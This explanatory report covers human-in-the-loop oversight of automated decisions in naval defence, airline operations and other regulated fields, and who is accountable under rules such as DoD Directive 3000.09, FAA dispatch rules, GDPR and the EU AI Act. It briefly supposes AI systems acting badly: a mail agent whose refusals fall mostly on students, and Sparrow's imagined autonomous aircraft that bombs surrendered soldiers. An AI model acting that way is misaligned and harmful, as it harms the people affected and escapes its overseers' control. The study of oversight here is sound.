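# Human-in-the-loop requirements for automated decisions, and who is accountable for decisions made at run time

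## What does it mean for a person to be in the loop of an automated decision?

A human-in-the-loop requirement prevents a machine from carrying out certain decisions until a person approves them. Armed forces apply such requirements to weapons, and aviation regulators apply them to the release of flights. Usually, software detects events, works out plans and recommends one, while the most serious decisions are reserved for a named person in a specific post. Rule-makers generally expect that person to answer for the result as well. But the person who approves a decision is not always the one accountable for it, and most of the difficulty of the subject lies in those cases.

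The phrase "in the loop" is older than present-day AI, and people use it loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three traditions. In aviation, the person in the loop is a user who must prevent harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it is someone who authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, it is someone whose feedback helps train the model. Only the aviation and weapons senses concern who controls a decision while the machine is working.

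Decisions to fire at a particular aircraft or cancel tonight's flight are run-time decisions. Engineers make design decisions earlier, when they choose what the software can detect, then test and configure it. Those decisions affect everything that follows, and a bad one may deserve more blame than anything an operator does later. Still, an engineer who set a radar's sensitivity two years ago did not decide to fire at a particular aircraft today.

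### Two settings

A warship's crew fights from the combat information centre (called the operations room on British ships), where sailors assemble sensor data and direct the weapons. Ziezulewicz (2025) reports in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* that between 10 and 20 people are on watch there on US Navy ships, under a tactical action officer. They work with tracks, which are the combat system's records of detected objects, each giving one object's position, movement and presumed identity. De Greef and Arciszewski explain in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* that the team has to work out what type of craft each track is and whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile, then how dangerous it is and whether to use force. Bailey, Evans and Timmerman (2025) imagine a group of warships that loses its satellite voice circuits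 just as warning of a missile launch comes in, and estimate that the crews might have only minutes to respond. If the radar picks up a missile late, they have seconds. A wrong decision can kill people by letting a weapon through or by shooting down a friendly aircraft. An officer told Ziezulewicz that a missile from Yemen is easy to recognise, but that a drone is harder to identify because it flies like an aeroplane.

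An airline operations control centre is calmer. Its staff monitor the day's flights and repair the schedule when a storm or technical fault disrupts it. They delay or cancel flights, swap aircraft, call in reserve crews and rebook passengers. Each choice affects the others because the same aircraft and crews are needed for later flights. Staff have minutes to hours to decide. The stakes are mostly money and punctuality, but they also make safety decisions, such as how much fuel to load, whether to route a flight around bad weather and where to divert it. In US scheduled service, a licensed flight dispatcher on the ground does much of this work, planning and releasing the flight and sharing responsibility for it with the captain.

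### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses a causal test to distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. The paper calls the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch.

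A person is in the loop if an automated decision takes effect only when they sign it, even if the software finished its calculation long before and the signing has become routine. A supervisor who watches the same results and could stop one, but need not sign anything, is on the loop. A rough test is to suppose that the person has fallen asleep. If nothing further happens, they were in the loop. If the decision goes ahead, they were on the loop at most, and if they couldn't have changed it even when awake, they were out of the loop.

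Whether a person is in the loop depends on the decision, so it makes little sense to ask the question about a whole car or ship. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver must confirm each lane change (a gate) and can override the choice of route (a switch), but emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or override it.

The test also depends on where the process begins. An automatic gun fires only if somebody has set it to automatic. If the process starts with that setting, the person who chose it is a gate for every later shot. If it starts when the radar detects a target, the gun runs without anyone. The later starting point is surely the right one for run-time decisions, because somebody turned on every machine, and a rule that counted this as approval would exclude none of them.

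A person's role also depends on how the equipment is used, not just on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone from the US defence company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision once the drone has found a possible target. The hardware allows both arrangements, and whoever deploys the drone chooses between them.

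### Approval and veto

An older scale ranks these arrangements by how much the computer does on its own. It goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, and its ten levels run from a person who does everything to a computer that acts without consulting anyone. In the later version that Baum and Laux quote, the computer at level 5 "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) has a five-level scale for weapons that also includes these two steps, one after the other.

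Levels 5 and 6 are adjacent on the ladder, with the machine having a little more authority at level 6. Baum and Laux object that the person's role has changed in kind, from a gate the action must pass through to a switch that can stop it. If the person does not respond, the action stops at an approval step but goes ahead at a veto step. An officer may be silent because she agrees, but also because she is busy with another track or her headset has failed, and the software cannot distinguish these cases.

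The difference between a veto and an approval step is clearest when time is short. A two-second veto window is effectively full automation, since hardly anyone can read a display, form a view and press a button in that time. With a two-second approval step, the machine still waits for a response, so either the action comes too late or the person approves without looking. Neither design is always safer. If nobody approves an airline's recovery plan, some flights leave late, but if nobody approves a defensive missile, the ship may be hit. The designer has to choose whether an unanswered prompt will risk a wrong action or a missed one.

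Labels don't reliably show which choice the designers made. In the Dutch naval design that de Greef and Arciszewski describe, the software at the level called "consent" only points out where its assessment of the situation differs from the officer's.

### Correction during, after and before the event

A person on the loop need not be watching live. Baum and Laux distinguish three times at which correction can happen.

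Synchronous correction happens during the event. The familiar example is a supervisor at a screen with a stop button. Only synchronous correction can change the decision being made.

Asynchronous correction means reading logs or auditing results after the event and adjusting how the system behaves next time. The review corrects something only if somebody uses the findings to change the system. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed one case for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and its 159 students, with at least five to comment on each week. By the time a tutor found a bad answer, the student had already read it. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the tutors' feedback first, so it went into the assistant only once during the study. The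 tutors never became sure that their interventions made a difference.

Anticipatory correction is advance authorisation, in which a person sets beforehand the conditions under which the system may act without asking. This is close to design, but Baum and Laux distinguish the two in three ways. Advance authorisation happens while the system is in service, it applies to a particular deployment, and the person can review what the system did and revise the conditions. They class a choice that nobody can revisit as design.

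Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, say that such an authorisation should state the purposes of the task and the limits on what the software may do. It should also list the considerations to weigh where the rules give no answer, and the triggers, such as high uncertainty or an unfamiliar situation, at which the software must hand the decision back. An advance authorisation can therefore include gates, at which a person must decide. Their main example is an AI agent that handles the correspondence of a research-group leader. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week its refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision. The leader finds this pattern by comparing the week's record with what she wanted the agent to do, and then rewrites the conditions. Approving each refusal individually would not have exposed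 the pattern.

That remedy requires small, survivable mistakes to learn from. A mail agent makes dozens of decisions an hour, but a ship may go through a whole deployment without firing its automatic gun outside exercises. Its officers then have little besides those exercises from which to judge whether they set the conditions well.

Which arrangement is practical depends largely on how much time there is. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, recommend a person in the loop for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, and a person on the loop where human decisions may be too slow. They reserve the out-of-the-loop arrangement for places where regular communication is impossible. By that reasoning, approval steps suit the airline office much better than the warship. Yet the warship's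 decisions are the ones people most want a human to make, and this conflict eventually comes up in nearly every argument about these rules.

Software in both settings may also be a multi-agent system, in which several programs, each with its own task or goal, coordinate or negotiate to reach a joint decision. In an airline, one program might look for a spare aircraft, another for a legal crew and a third for passengers' connections, until they agree on a plan. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) gives a fictional example set after an earthquake. A supply robot is blocking a rescue robot on a narrow route and agrees to go round. It meets an obstacle that was not on the map, the supplies arrive hours late, and the condition of the wounded worsens. The human operator had set the priorities beforehand and could have overridden the robots, but no person approved their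 agreement, and the operator reconstructs what happened only afterwards by questioning the robots one by one. An approval step at the end of the negotiation would have put a person in the loop of the final plan, but would not by itself have shown that person what each program had given up to reach it.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

The operator in that story soon has to answer for an order too. Worried by the unmapped obstacle, the operator tells the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone their maintenance. A few days later, several of them stop working. A supervisor investigates and faults the operator for not consulting a technician.

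Scholars use these terms very inconsistently. Cranefield and Oren cite a review that found 113 different conceptions of accountability in 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations. But a few distinctions are enough for most purposes.

*Responsibility* can mean the duty to carry out a future task or having brought about a past result. Several people can share it. Engineers also call software responsible for a task, meaning only that the task is assigned to it.

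*Accountability* is a relation between two parties in which one owes an explanation and the other may demand it, question it, judge it and impose consequences. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) takes this view from the political scientist Mark Bovens and concludes that one must ask who owes an account, to whom, for which conduct and with what consequences. An officer may owe one account to the navy and another to a court. The paper treats the authority to approve an action as a separate matter, so having that authority does not settle who must explain the action. Business managers often insist that one person hold both. In the charts they use to allocate work, many people may be responsible for an activity, but exactly one is accountable, the person with the power to say yes or no. Similarly, the accountable person in the safety rules is someone identifiable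 who must explain the decision and bear its legal or professional consequences.

*Liability* is exposure to a legal penalty or a claim for compensation, and it varies by country and type of case. A company can be liable even if none of its staff did anything wrong.

Baum and colleagues point out that a person who must answer for a harm is not necessarily to blame for it. She may justify what happened by showing that it was right in the circumstances, or excuse it by conceding the fault and showing that she could not reasonably have known.

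### One officer, three decisions

Suppose a tactical action officer is on watch when a track appears 30 kilometres away, closing at 300 metres a second. It will reach the ship in about 100 seconds.

A warship's combat system detects an incoming missile, recommends firing an interceptor, and waits for an officer's approval. If she does nothing, the interceptor does not launch, so she is in the loop for that decision. The system also announces that it will launch decoys in ten seconds unless she stops it. If she does nothing, the decoys launch, so she is on the loop for that decision. That morning, before the ship entered the strait, she had set the close-range gun to fire automatically at anything within two kilometres approaching faster than 200 metres a second. At two kilometres, the incoming missile is less than seven seconds away. She may have a stop button for the gun too, but with so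 little time, she influences whether it fires mainly through the settings she chose beforehand.

Investigators will later ask her different questions about each system. They will ask why she approved the missile. They will also ask why she let the decoys launch, but they should first establish whether ten seconds gave her a fair chance to notice. For the gun, they can fairly examine only the conditions she chose. If it hit a friendly jet returning low and fast, they should ask whether she should have foreseen such a jet when she chose them. If it fired at something outside those conditions, the people who built and maintain it have more to explain than she does.

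Even for the missile, where she was plainly a gate, the officer's judgement depended on the machine. She saw only a track compiled by the combat system, never the aircraft itself. A former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz that when a drone and a friendly jet fly on the same bearing and at the same range, watchstanders or the radar system can swap the two tracks. Baum and Laux treat this kind of dependence as separate from gates and switches. A judge can check a computer's risk score against the case file and the defendant in court, but a surgeon who sees the edge of a tumour only through a computer overlay has nothing to check it against. The officer is somewhere between the two, because she can interrogate the track again or ask another ship what its radar shows, if she has time within the 100 seconds.

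## Which rules require a human decision, and whom do they name?

US policy permits all three arrangements on that officer's ship, including the gun that fires without human approval. American airline rules are stricter about a much less urgent decision, requiring a licensed dispatcher to authorise almost every scheduled flight before it starts. Such rules differ in which decisions require a human, whom they name, what that person must do and what they exempt.

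### Human judgment over the use of force

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and now in a version from January 2023. Its central sentence requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Pentagon's directive does not require anyone to approve a particular shot. The judgment may come at the moment of firing, or hours earlier when somebody switches the weapon to automatic. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, as saying that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system. The directive also does not define an "appropriate" level of judgment. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United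 Nations explained in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. That is a fair reason for flexibility in a policy that covers many kinds of weapon, but without a definition, an investigator has little to measure an officer's conduct against.

The directive defines types of weapon more exactly. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track, identify and rank targets, and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which ones to engage. The interceptor missile that needs the officer's approval is therefore semi-autonomous.

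A group must be a particular one, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, rather than all aircraft of one model. The limits of the group can become unclear after launch. In a Just Security example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one, and it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be accountable for an unlawful strike.

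Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", which is close to having a person on the loop. Their operators must be able to intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition sets no minimum reaction time. Because the test is about damage, a gun could arguably meet it even if nobody could stop the first burst, as long as someone could stop the gun before the harm became unacceptable. The officer's close-range gun probably qualifies on that reading, although an operator might not be able to stop it in time to save the first friendly jet that crosses the two-kilometre line.

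Under the directive, everyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon in service must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders on when it may fire. The directive leaves run-time decisions to "commanders and operators" and doesn't single out one person as accountable. It does name the office-holders who must approve the weapon itself. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before they enter service.

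### The exemption for crewed ships

Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from that senior review if they defend installations with people in them, or craft with people on board, such as crewed ships, against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack uses more weapons at once than the defenders can deal with individually. The targets must be "materiel", meaning equipment such as missiles and drones.

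The exemption for fast ship defence removes only the review by senior officials. The weapon must still allow appropriate human judgment, and its users must still take care and obey the law. It must pass realistic tests and a legal review. It must stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off the engagement or request further input from the operator. The department's acquisition rules must require officials to document why the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding.

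Commanders also need senior approval to use an exempted weapon for anything outside the exemption, so setting the same gun to fire automatically at people on shore would require a new decision in Washington. Within those limits, much of the remaining human judgment is in choosing to switch the gun to automatic, because a supervisor can do little in the last seconds.

Weapons used to defend uncrewed vessels and vehicles are also exempt from the review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not apply at all to mines, cyber weapons or manually guided munitions.

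The directive does not name who is accountable, but for a US warship, the Navy's regulations do. Article 0802 of the US Navy Regulations makes the commanding officer's responsibility for the ship "absolute", unless a competent authority has relieved that officer or the regulations provide otherwise. The commanding officer may delegate authority to subordinates, including the tactical action officer on watch, but stays responsible. Under the standing rules of engagement, unit commanders also have both a right and an obligation to defend their units. A captain who is asleep when the gun fires is not in the loop for that shot, but she must still account for it to the Navy.

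### Attempts to rewrite the American rule

The directive's text may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon's directives website still carries the 2023 version. The memorandum also provides that commanders and heads of agencies "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting obligations that concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy rather than weapons.

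A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hurried rewrite and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire resulting from decision-support software's targeting recommendations. The present rule applies only to weapon systems, so a program that merely recommends targets to an officer may fall outside it, however heavily the officer relies on the recommendation. According to Just Security, it is similarly unclear where the directive would place AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders.

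*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would put the human-judgment rule for autonomous weapons into statute. The draft would require the department to ensure that "personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", and to design and use these systems so that commanders and operators can "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and fall back on manual control. The draft would also prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

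A less prominent clause, which requires records of the data and logic behind target selection, may be the most useful for accountability. Without such records, an officer who approved a bad recommendation may be unable to show why it looked sound. The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

Liang reports that the committee's text largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). Their bill divides weapons between two "levels of human judgment", level 1 if a failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. These definitions describe the danger from the weapon without stating what a person must do. Other clauses do require personnel to monitor AI-enabled autonomous weapons consistently and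 to have a means of switching them off. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reasonably objects that the defence bill does not detail what human judgment would look like.

The Coons-Reed bill also has a wider exemption for fast defence than the directive does. It would exempt operator-supervised weapons that intercept time-critical or saturation attacks, whether they defend a crewed ship or anyone else, from both its reviews and its duty to exercise human judgment. The bill separately bans lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", and the exemption does not mention that ban. Pentagon lawyers would have to work out what the ban still requires for a ship's gun. The directive's duties would continue to apply unless the Pentagon removed them in its rewrite.

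Another exemption in the bill would allow a weapon that no operator continuously monitors if the defence secretary found it safer and more reliable for its intended use than the supervised alternatives. The secretary would then notify the congressional defence committees, any of which could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. The exemption is unusual among human-control rules because it treats supervision as a means to safety, so a better machine could make supervision unnecessary.

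None of these clauses is law. The Senate committee reported its bill on 16 June, and the House passed its own on 22 July. Liang describes the earlier House committee version as sparer, instructing the Pentagon to update its policy and deferring more on the details. On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text. The House text of the same date is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers still had differences to settle. The June clauses are evidence of what the Senate committee wanted, but negotiators may have changed or dropped them since.

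Allied governments use similar wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, quotes the British standard of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". NATO adds that clear human responsibility shall apply. These phrases commit governments to a principle without specifying which office-holder must act or when.

### Captains and dispatchers

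Section 91.3 of the US federal aviation regulations (14 CFR 91.3) makes the pilot in command, usually called the captain, directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the "final authority" over it. This duty covers the whole flight and doesn't depend on any particular decision. The rule makes no exception for automation, so the captain remains responsible even when an autopilot does most of the flying without anyone approving each action.

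In an emergency that requires immediate action, an aircraft's captain may depart from the general operating rules as far as needed to deal with it. The Federal Aviation Administration can then ask for a written report. The law thus gives a person more freedom to decide when time is short, whereas in ship defence a shortage of time is a reason to let the machine act alone.

For scheduled domestic flights, section 121.533 makes the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing each flight, while the airline is responsible for operational control as a whole. Section 121.535 does the same for scheduled international flights. For charter flights, section 121.537 puts the airline's director of operations in the dispatcher's place.

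Other sections turn this shared responsibility into an approval step. Except after short intermediate stops, no scheduled flight may start unless a dispatcher specifically authorises it. The captain and the dispatcher must both sign the release, and only if both believe the flight can be made safely, so neither can overrule the other's refusal. The dispatcher may let somebody else sign the release for a particular flight, but may not delegate the authority to dispatch. An airline would struggle to reconcile that rule with letting even very good software make the release decision.

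Once the flight has left, the captain is in command, and the dispatcher monitors the flight and passes on any information needed for its safety. The dispatcher must cancel or redispatch the flight if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it cannot continue safely as planned. If an emergency requires an immediate decision on the ground and the dispatcher cannot reach the crew, the dispatcher must declare the emergency and take whatever action they think necessary.

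All these duties concern safety. They don't require a dispatcher to approve the rebooking of passengers or a cancellation made to save money, so an airline could leave those choices to software. If a recovery plan swaps aircraft, each affected flight needs a valid release before it departs. The law therefore requires people to approve individual flights, but not the overall plan that rearranges them.

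European law gives the captain a very similar position. Regulation 923/2012 gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft while in command. Regulation 965/2012, which governs airline operations, makes the commander responsible for the safety of the aircraft and everyone on board, and allows departures from the rules in an emergency. However, it assigns operational control to the airline and has no equivalent of the US rule that makes the dispatcher jointly responsible with the captain for a flight's release. European airlines also employ dispatchers and may give them much the same work, but the law makes the captain and the company answerable for the release.

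### Masters and reactor operators

At sea, the captain's counterpart is the master. Under the SOLAS convention, the main treaty on safety at sea, the ship's owner and operating company may not prevent the master from making a decision that the master judges necessary to protect life or the marine environment. The International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships, which is voluntary for now, requires every such ship to have a human master, whatever its degree of autonomy. The master need not be on board but must have the means to intervene when necessary.

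The code thus keeps the master accountable while allowing the job to change a great deal. A master ashore may spend most of a voyage on the loop, watching a ship that steers itself round other traffic. The code applies to commercial cargo ships, so it does not cover uncrewed warships. The organisation plans to bring a mandatory version into force in 2032.

Nuclear regulation comes closer to requiring that a person operate the controls. Under a long-standing US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, 10 CFR 50.54, only licensed operators and supervised trainees may manipulate a reactor's controls. While the reactor is running, a licensed operator must be at the controls and a senior operator must be in the control room. The licensed operator at the controls must also know about and consent to the operation of any equipment elsewhere in the plant that could affect the reactor's power.

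The same rule also covers emergencies that the plant's licence does not adequately cover. Staff may depart from the licence conditions if public safety immediately requires it, but a licensed senior operator must approve the action first. The operator is approving, at run time, a decision that nobody could have authorised in advance. The reactor's protection system, however, must be able to shut the reactor down automatically. Regulators leave improvised decisions to a person but automate the predictable decision to shut down, which is usually the safe choice. A ship's gun has no equivalent safe choice, because both firing and holding fire can kill people.

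### Administrative and commercial decisions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess a system's likely effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and to assign it one of four levels. At levels I and II, where the effects are small or fairly easy to reverse, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. National security systems are exempt.

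The Canadian directive also makes a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for complying with it. That official probably never sees an individual case. The employee who makes the final decision is in the loop, but the directive does not name that employee's post. With an autopilot, by contrast, the law names the captain but does not require the captain to approve each action.

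Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome. The organisation may choose anyone to intervene on its behalf, although European data-protection authorities say that this person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

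Organisations may try to avoid Article 22 by adding a person who merely passes on the result, because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. A bank had refused a loan after a German credit agency calculated the applicant's score, and the agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Under this reasoning, having an employee at the end of the process does not necessarily take it outside Article 22.

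The EU AI Act applies more widely but usually requires less of the person. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), and disregard the output or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

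Most of these requirements would put a person on the loop. The exception is remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum where the double check is deemed disproportionate under that law. The police are among the most likely users of such systems.

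The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for its listed high-risk uses, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act does not cover military systems, and aircraft remain mainly under aviation law. An airline's crew-scheduling software could still count as high-risk if it assigned work according to employees' individual behaviour or traits.

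### Named people and people who are merely present

Aviation, shipping and nuclear rules name an office, and the holder's identity is normally on record before anything goes wrong. For example, the flight release lists the captain's and dispatcher's names. The Pentagon's directive names only broad roles, so an investigator must use navy regulations and the ship's own orders to identify the individual. The GDPR and the AI Act require that a suitable human be available, but place their main legal duties on organisations. Canada's directive requires a human to decide, without specifying who, and makes a named official accountable for the system.

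| Rule | What triggers the duty | Who | What they must do | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | Design and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | "Commanders and operators" | Exercise appropriate judgment and care | Fast defence of crewed ships skips senior review only |
| U.S. Senate, Coons-Reed bill (not law) | Autonomous weapons and military AI | "Personnel" and operators | Exercise judgment, monitor, be able to switch off | Fast defence also escapes the main human-judgment duty |
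| 14 CFR 91.3 and 121.533 | Any flight; release of scheduled flights | Captain; captain and licensed dispatcher | Command the flight; jointly plan and release it | Captain may break rules in an emergency |
| EU Regulations 923/2012 and 965/2012 | Any flight; airline operations | Captain | Hold final authority and ensure safety | Captain may break rules in an emergency |
| IMO code for autonomous ships | Operation of an autonomous cargo ship | Master, on board or ashore | Be able to intervene | Voluntary for now |
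| 10 CFR 50.54 | Reactor operation; emergency departures from the licence | Licensed operator; senior operator | Handle the controls; approve departures | Automatic shutdown needs no approval |
| Canada's automated-decision directive | Federal decisions at levels III and IV | A human; a senior official for compliance | Make the final decision; ensure compliance | National security systems |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | A human acting for the organisation | Intervene when the person asks | Contract, legal authorisation, explicit consent |
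| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of high-risk AI systems | Competent "natural persons" | Oversee, override or stop; two must verify biometric matches | Military and national security systems |

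## Why do safety regimes want one identifiable person to answer?

The US Navy makes a captain answer for a shot fired while she slept, whereas the GDPR requires only that some suitable person be able to review a case. Such different rules probably serve different purposes. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several roles that a human might play in an automated decision, including correcting errors, adding resilience, supplying justifications, protecting dignity and carrying accountability. Five arguments for requiring a human recur in the debate, and a rule that satisfies one may not address another at all.

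### Testing cannot cover every situation

Engineers can test software only against situations they have recorded or imagined. Some situations that arise in use will be new, and the software may handle them badly. Something independent should therefore check its most serious decisions while it runs, and a person is the obvious candidate.

The premise about new situations is hard to dispute. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes decision aids as brittle because no model accounts for every relevant condition. But some environments produce far more surprises than others. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues from his experience leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan that software cannot replace human judgment in close ground combat, where a figure at a window may be hanging laundry or preparing to fire. But he accepts that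 autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. This exception covers much of ship defence, but not defence in a strait full of airliners and friendly jets.

The weaker premise is that a person provides an independent check. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) describes a fighter pilot who sees icons that software has prepared from radar data and marked as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, the pilot may repeat the software's mistake. Human sources can mislead in the same way. In Ramos's 2009 firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same wrong place. He authorised fire there, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome.

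A reviewer can also add errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer catches nine of the 10 but wrongly overturns 2% of the 990 correct decisions. That adds about 20 errors, so the total rises from 10 to about 21. The review may still be worthwhile if the nine errors she caught would have killed people and the 20 she added only cause delays.

Requiring a person to confirm every decision can also defeat the purpose of automation. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) discusses software that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. If a pathologist had to confirm each diagnosis, there would be no reason to have the software. One solution is to involve people only in doubtful cases. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes software that produces a set of possible answers, with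 a chosen probability that the set includes the right one. If the set contains one answer, the software acts alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, this improves the accuracy of the decisions that people and software make together. But the probability is reliable only if new cases resemble the ones used to calibrate the software, so the method helps least in the novel situations that raised the original concern.

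### Orders should not conflict

If two officers control the same missile, one may order a launch while the other orders the crew to hold fire. If five people share the approval, each may assume that another has checked the target. On this argument, every serious decision should have one decision-maker, who also answers for it.

People can sometimes share authority without giving conflicting orders. American captains and dispatchers can share the decision to release a flight because waiting on the ground is usually safe. When a missile is approaching, waiting may be the worst choice, so the crew needs to know whose order prevails.

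A separate problem is that responsibility for autonomous agents could become too diffuse to have any force, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) traces an AI system's behaviour to many contributions, from its training data to its testing and use, and finds that there may be no single one to blame. Naming one person solves this formally, but can let everyone else avoid responsibility.

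Baum and colleagues argue that holding one person more responsible doesn't make others less responsible. If someone sets poor conditions for an AI agent and a company's software ignores them, the person and the company can each owe a full explanation. That seems right for explanations, but compensation usually has to be divided among the parties, because a victim normally recovers a loss only once. One person can therefore be in command without being the only one who has to answer afterwards.

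### The responsibility gap

Matthias starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among suitable actions. For an ordinary machine, the manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user by stating what the machine will do. If somebody burns down their house with a normal candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

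Machines that keep learning in service disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building chose it. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for such cases, in which nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible.

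Sparrow applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for reasons of its own. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the risk, or if the machine's learning made its choice unpredictable.
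3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chose its own target.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such a machine in war.

Sparrow adds that the duty to distinguish legitimate targets from civilians makes sense only if we can identify who bears it. A machine cannot be tried for misidentifying a target, even if it can identify targets correctly.

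Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than it may seem to. He compares the autonomous weapons of his day to long-range artillery, whose users accept the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. A ship's gun that fires according to an officer's speed and distance settings is closer to artillery than to his imagined aircraft. The argument fits software that learns in service or forms its own plans better.

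Sparrow says human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armed forces to abandon it as combat speeds up and enemies jam communications. Even while it lasts, approval may not close the gap. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* distinguishes four gaps: nobody deserves the blame, nobody can explain the decision, the public gets no explanation, or nobody is both able and motivated to prevent the harm. A nominal supervisor gives investigators someone to punish but may leave all four gaps open.

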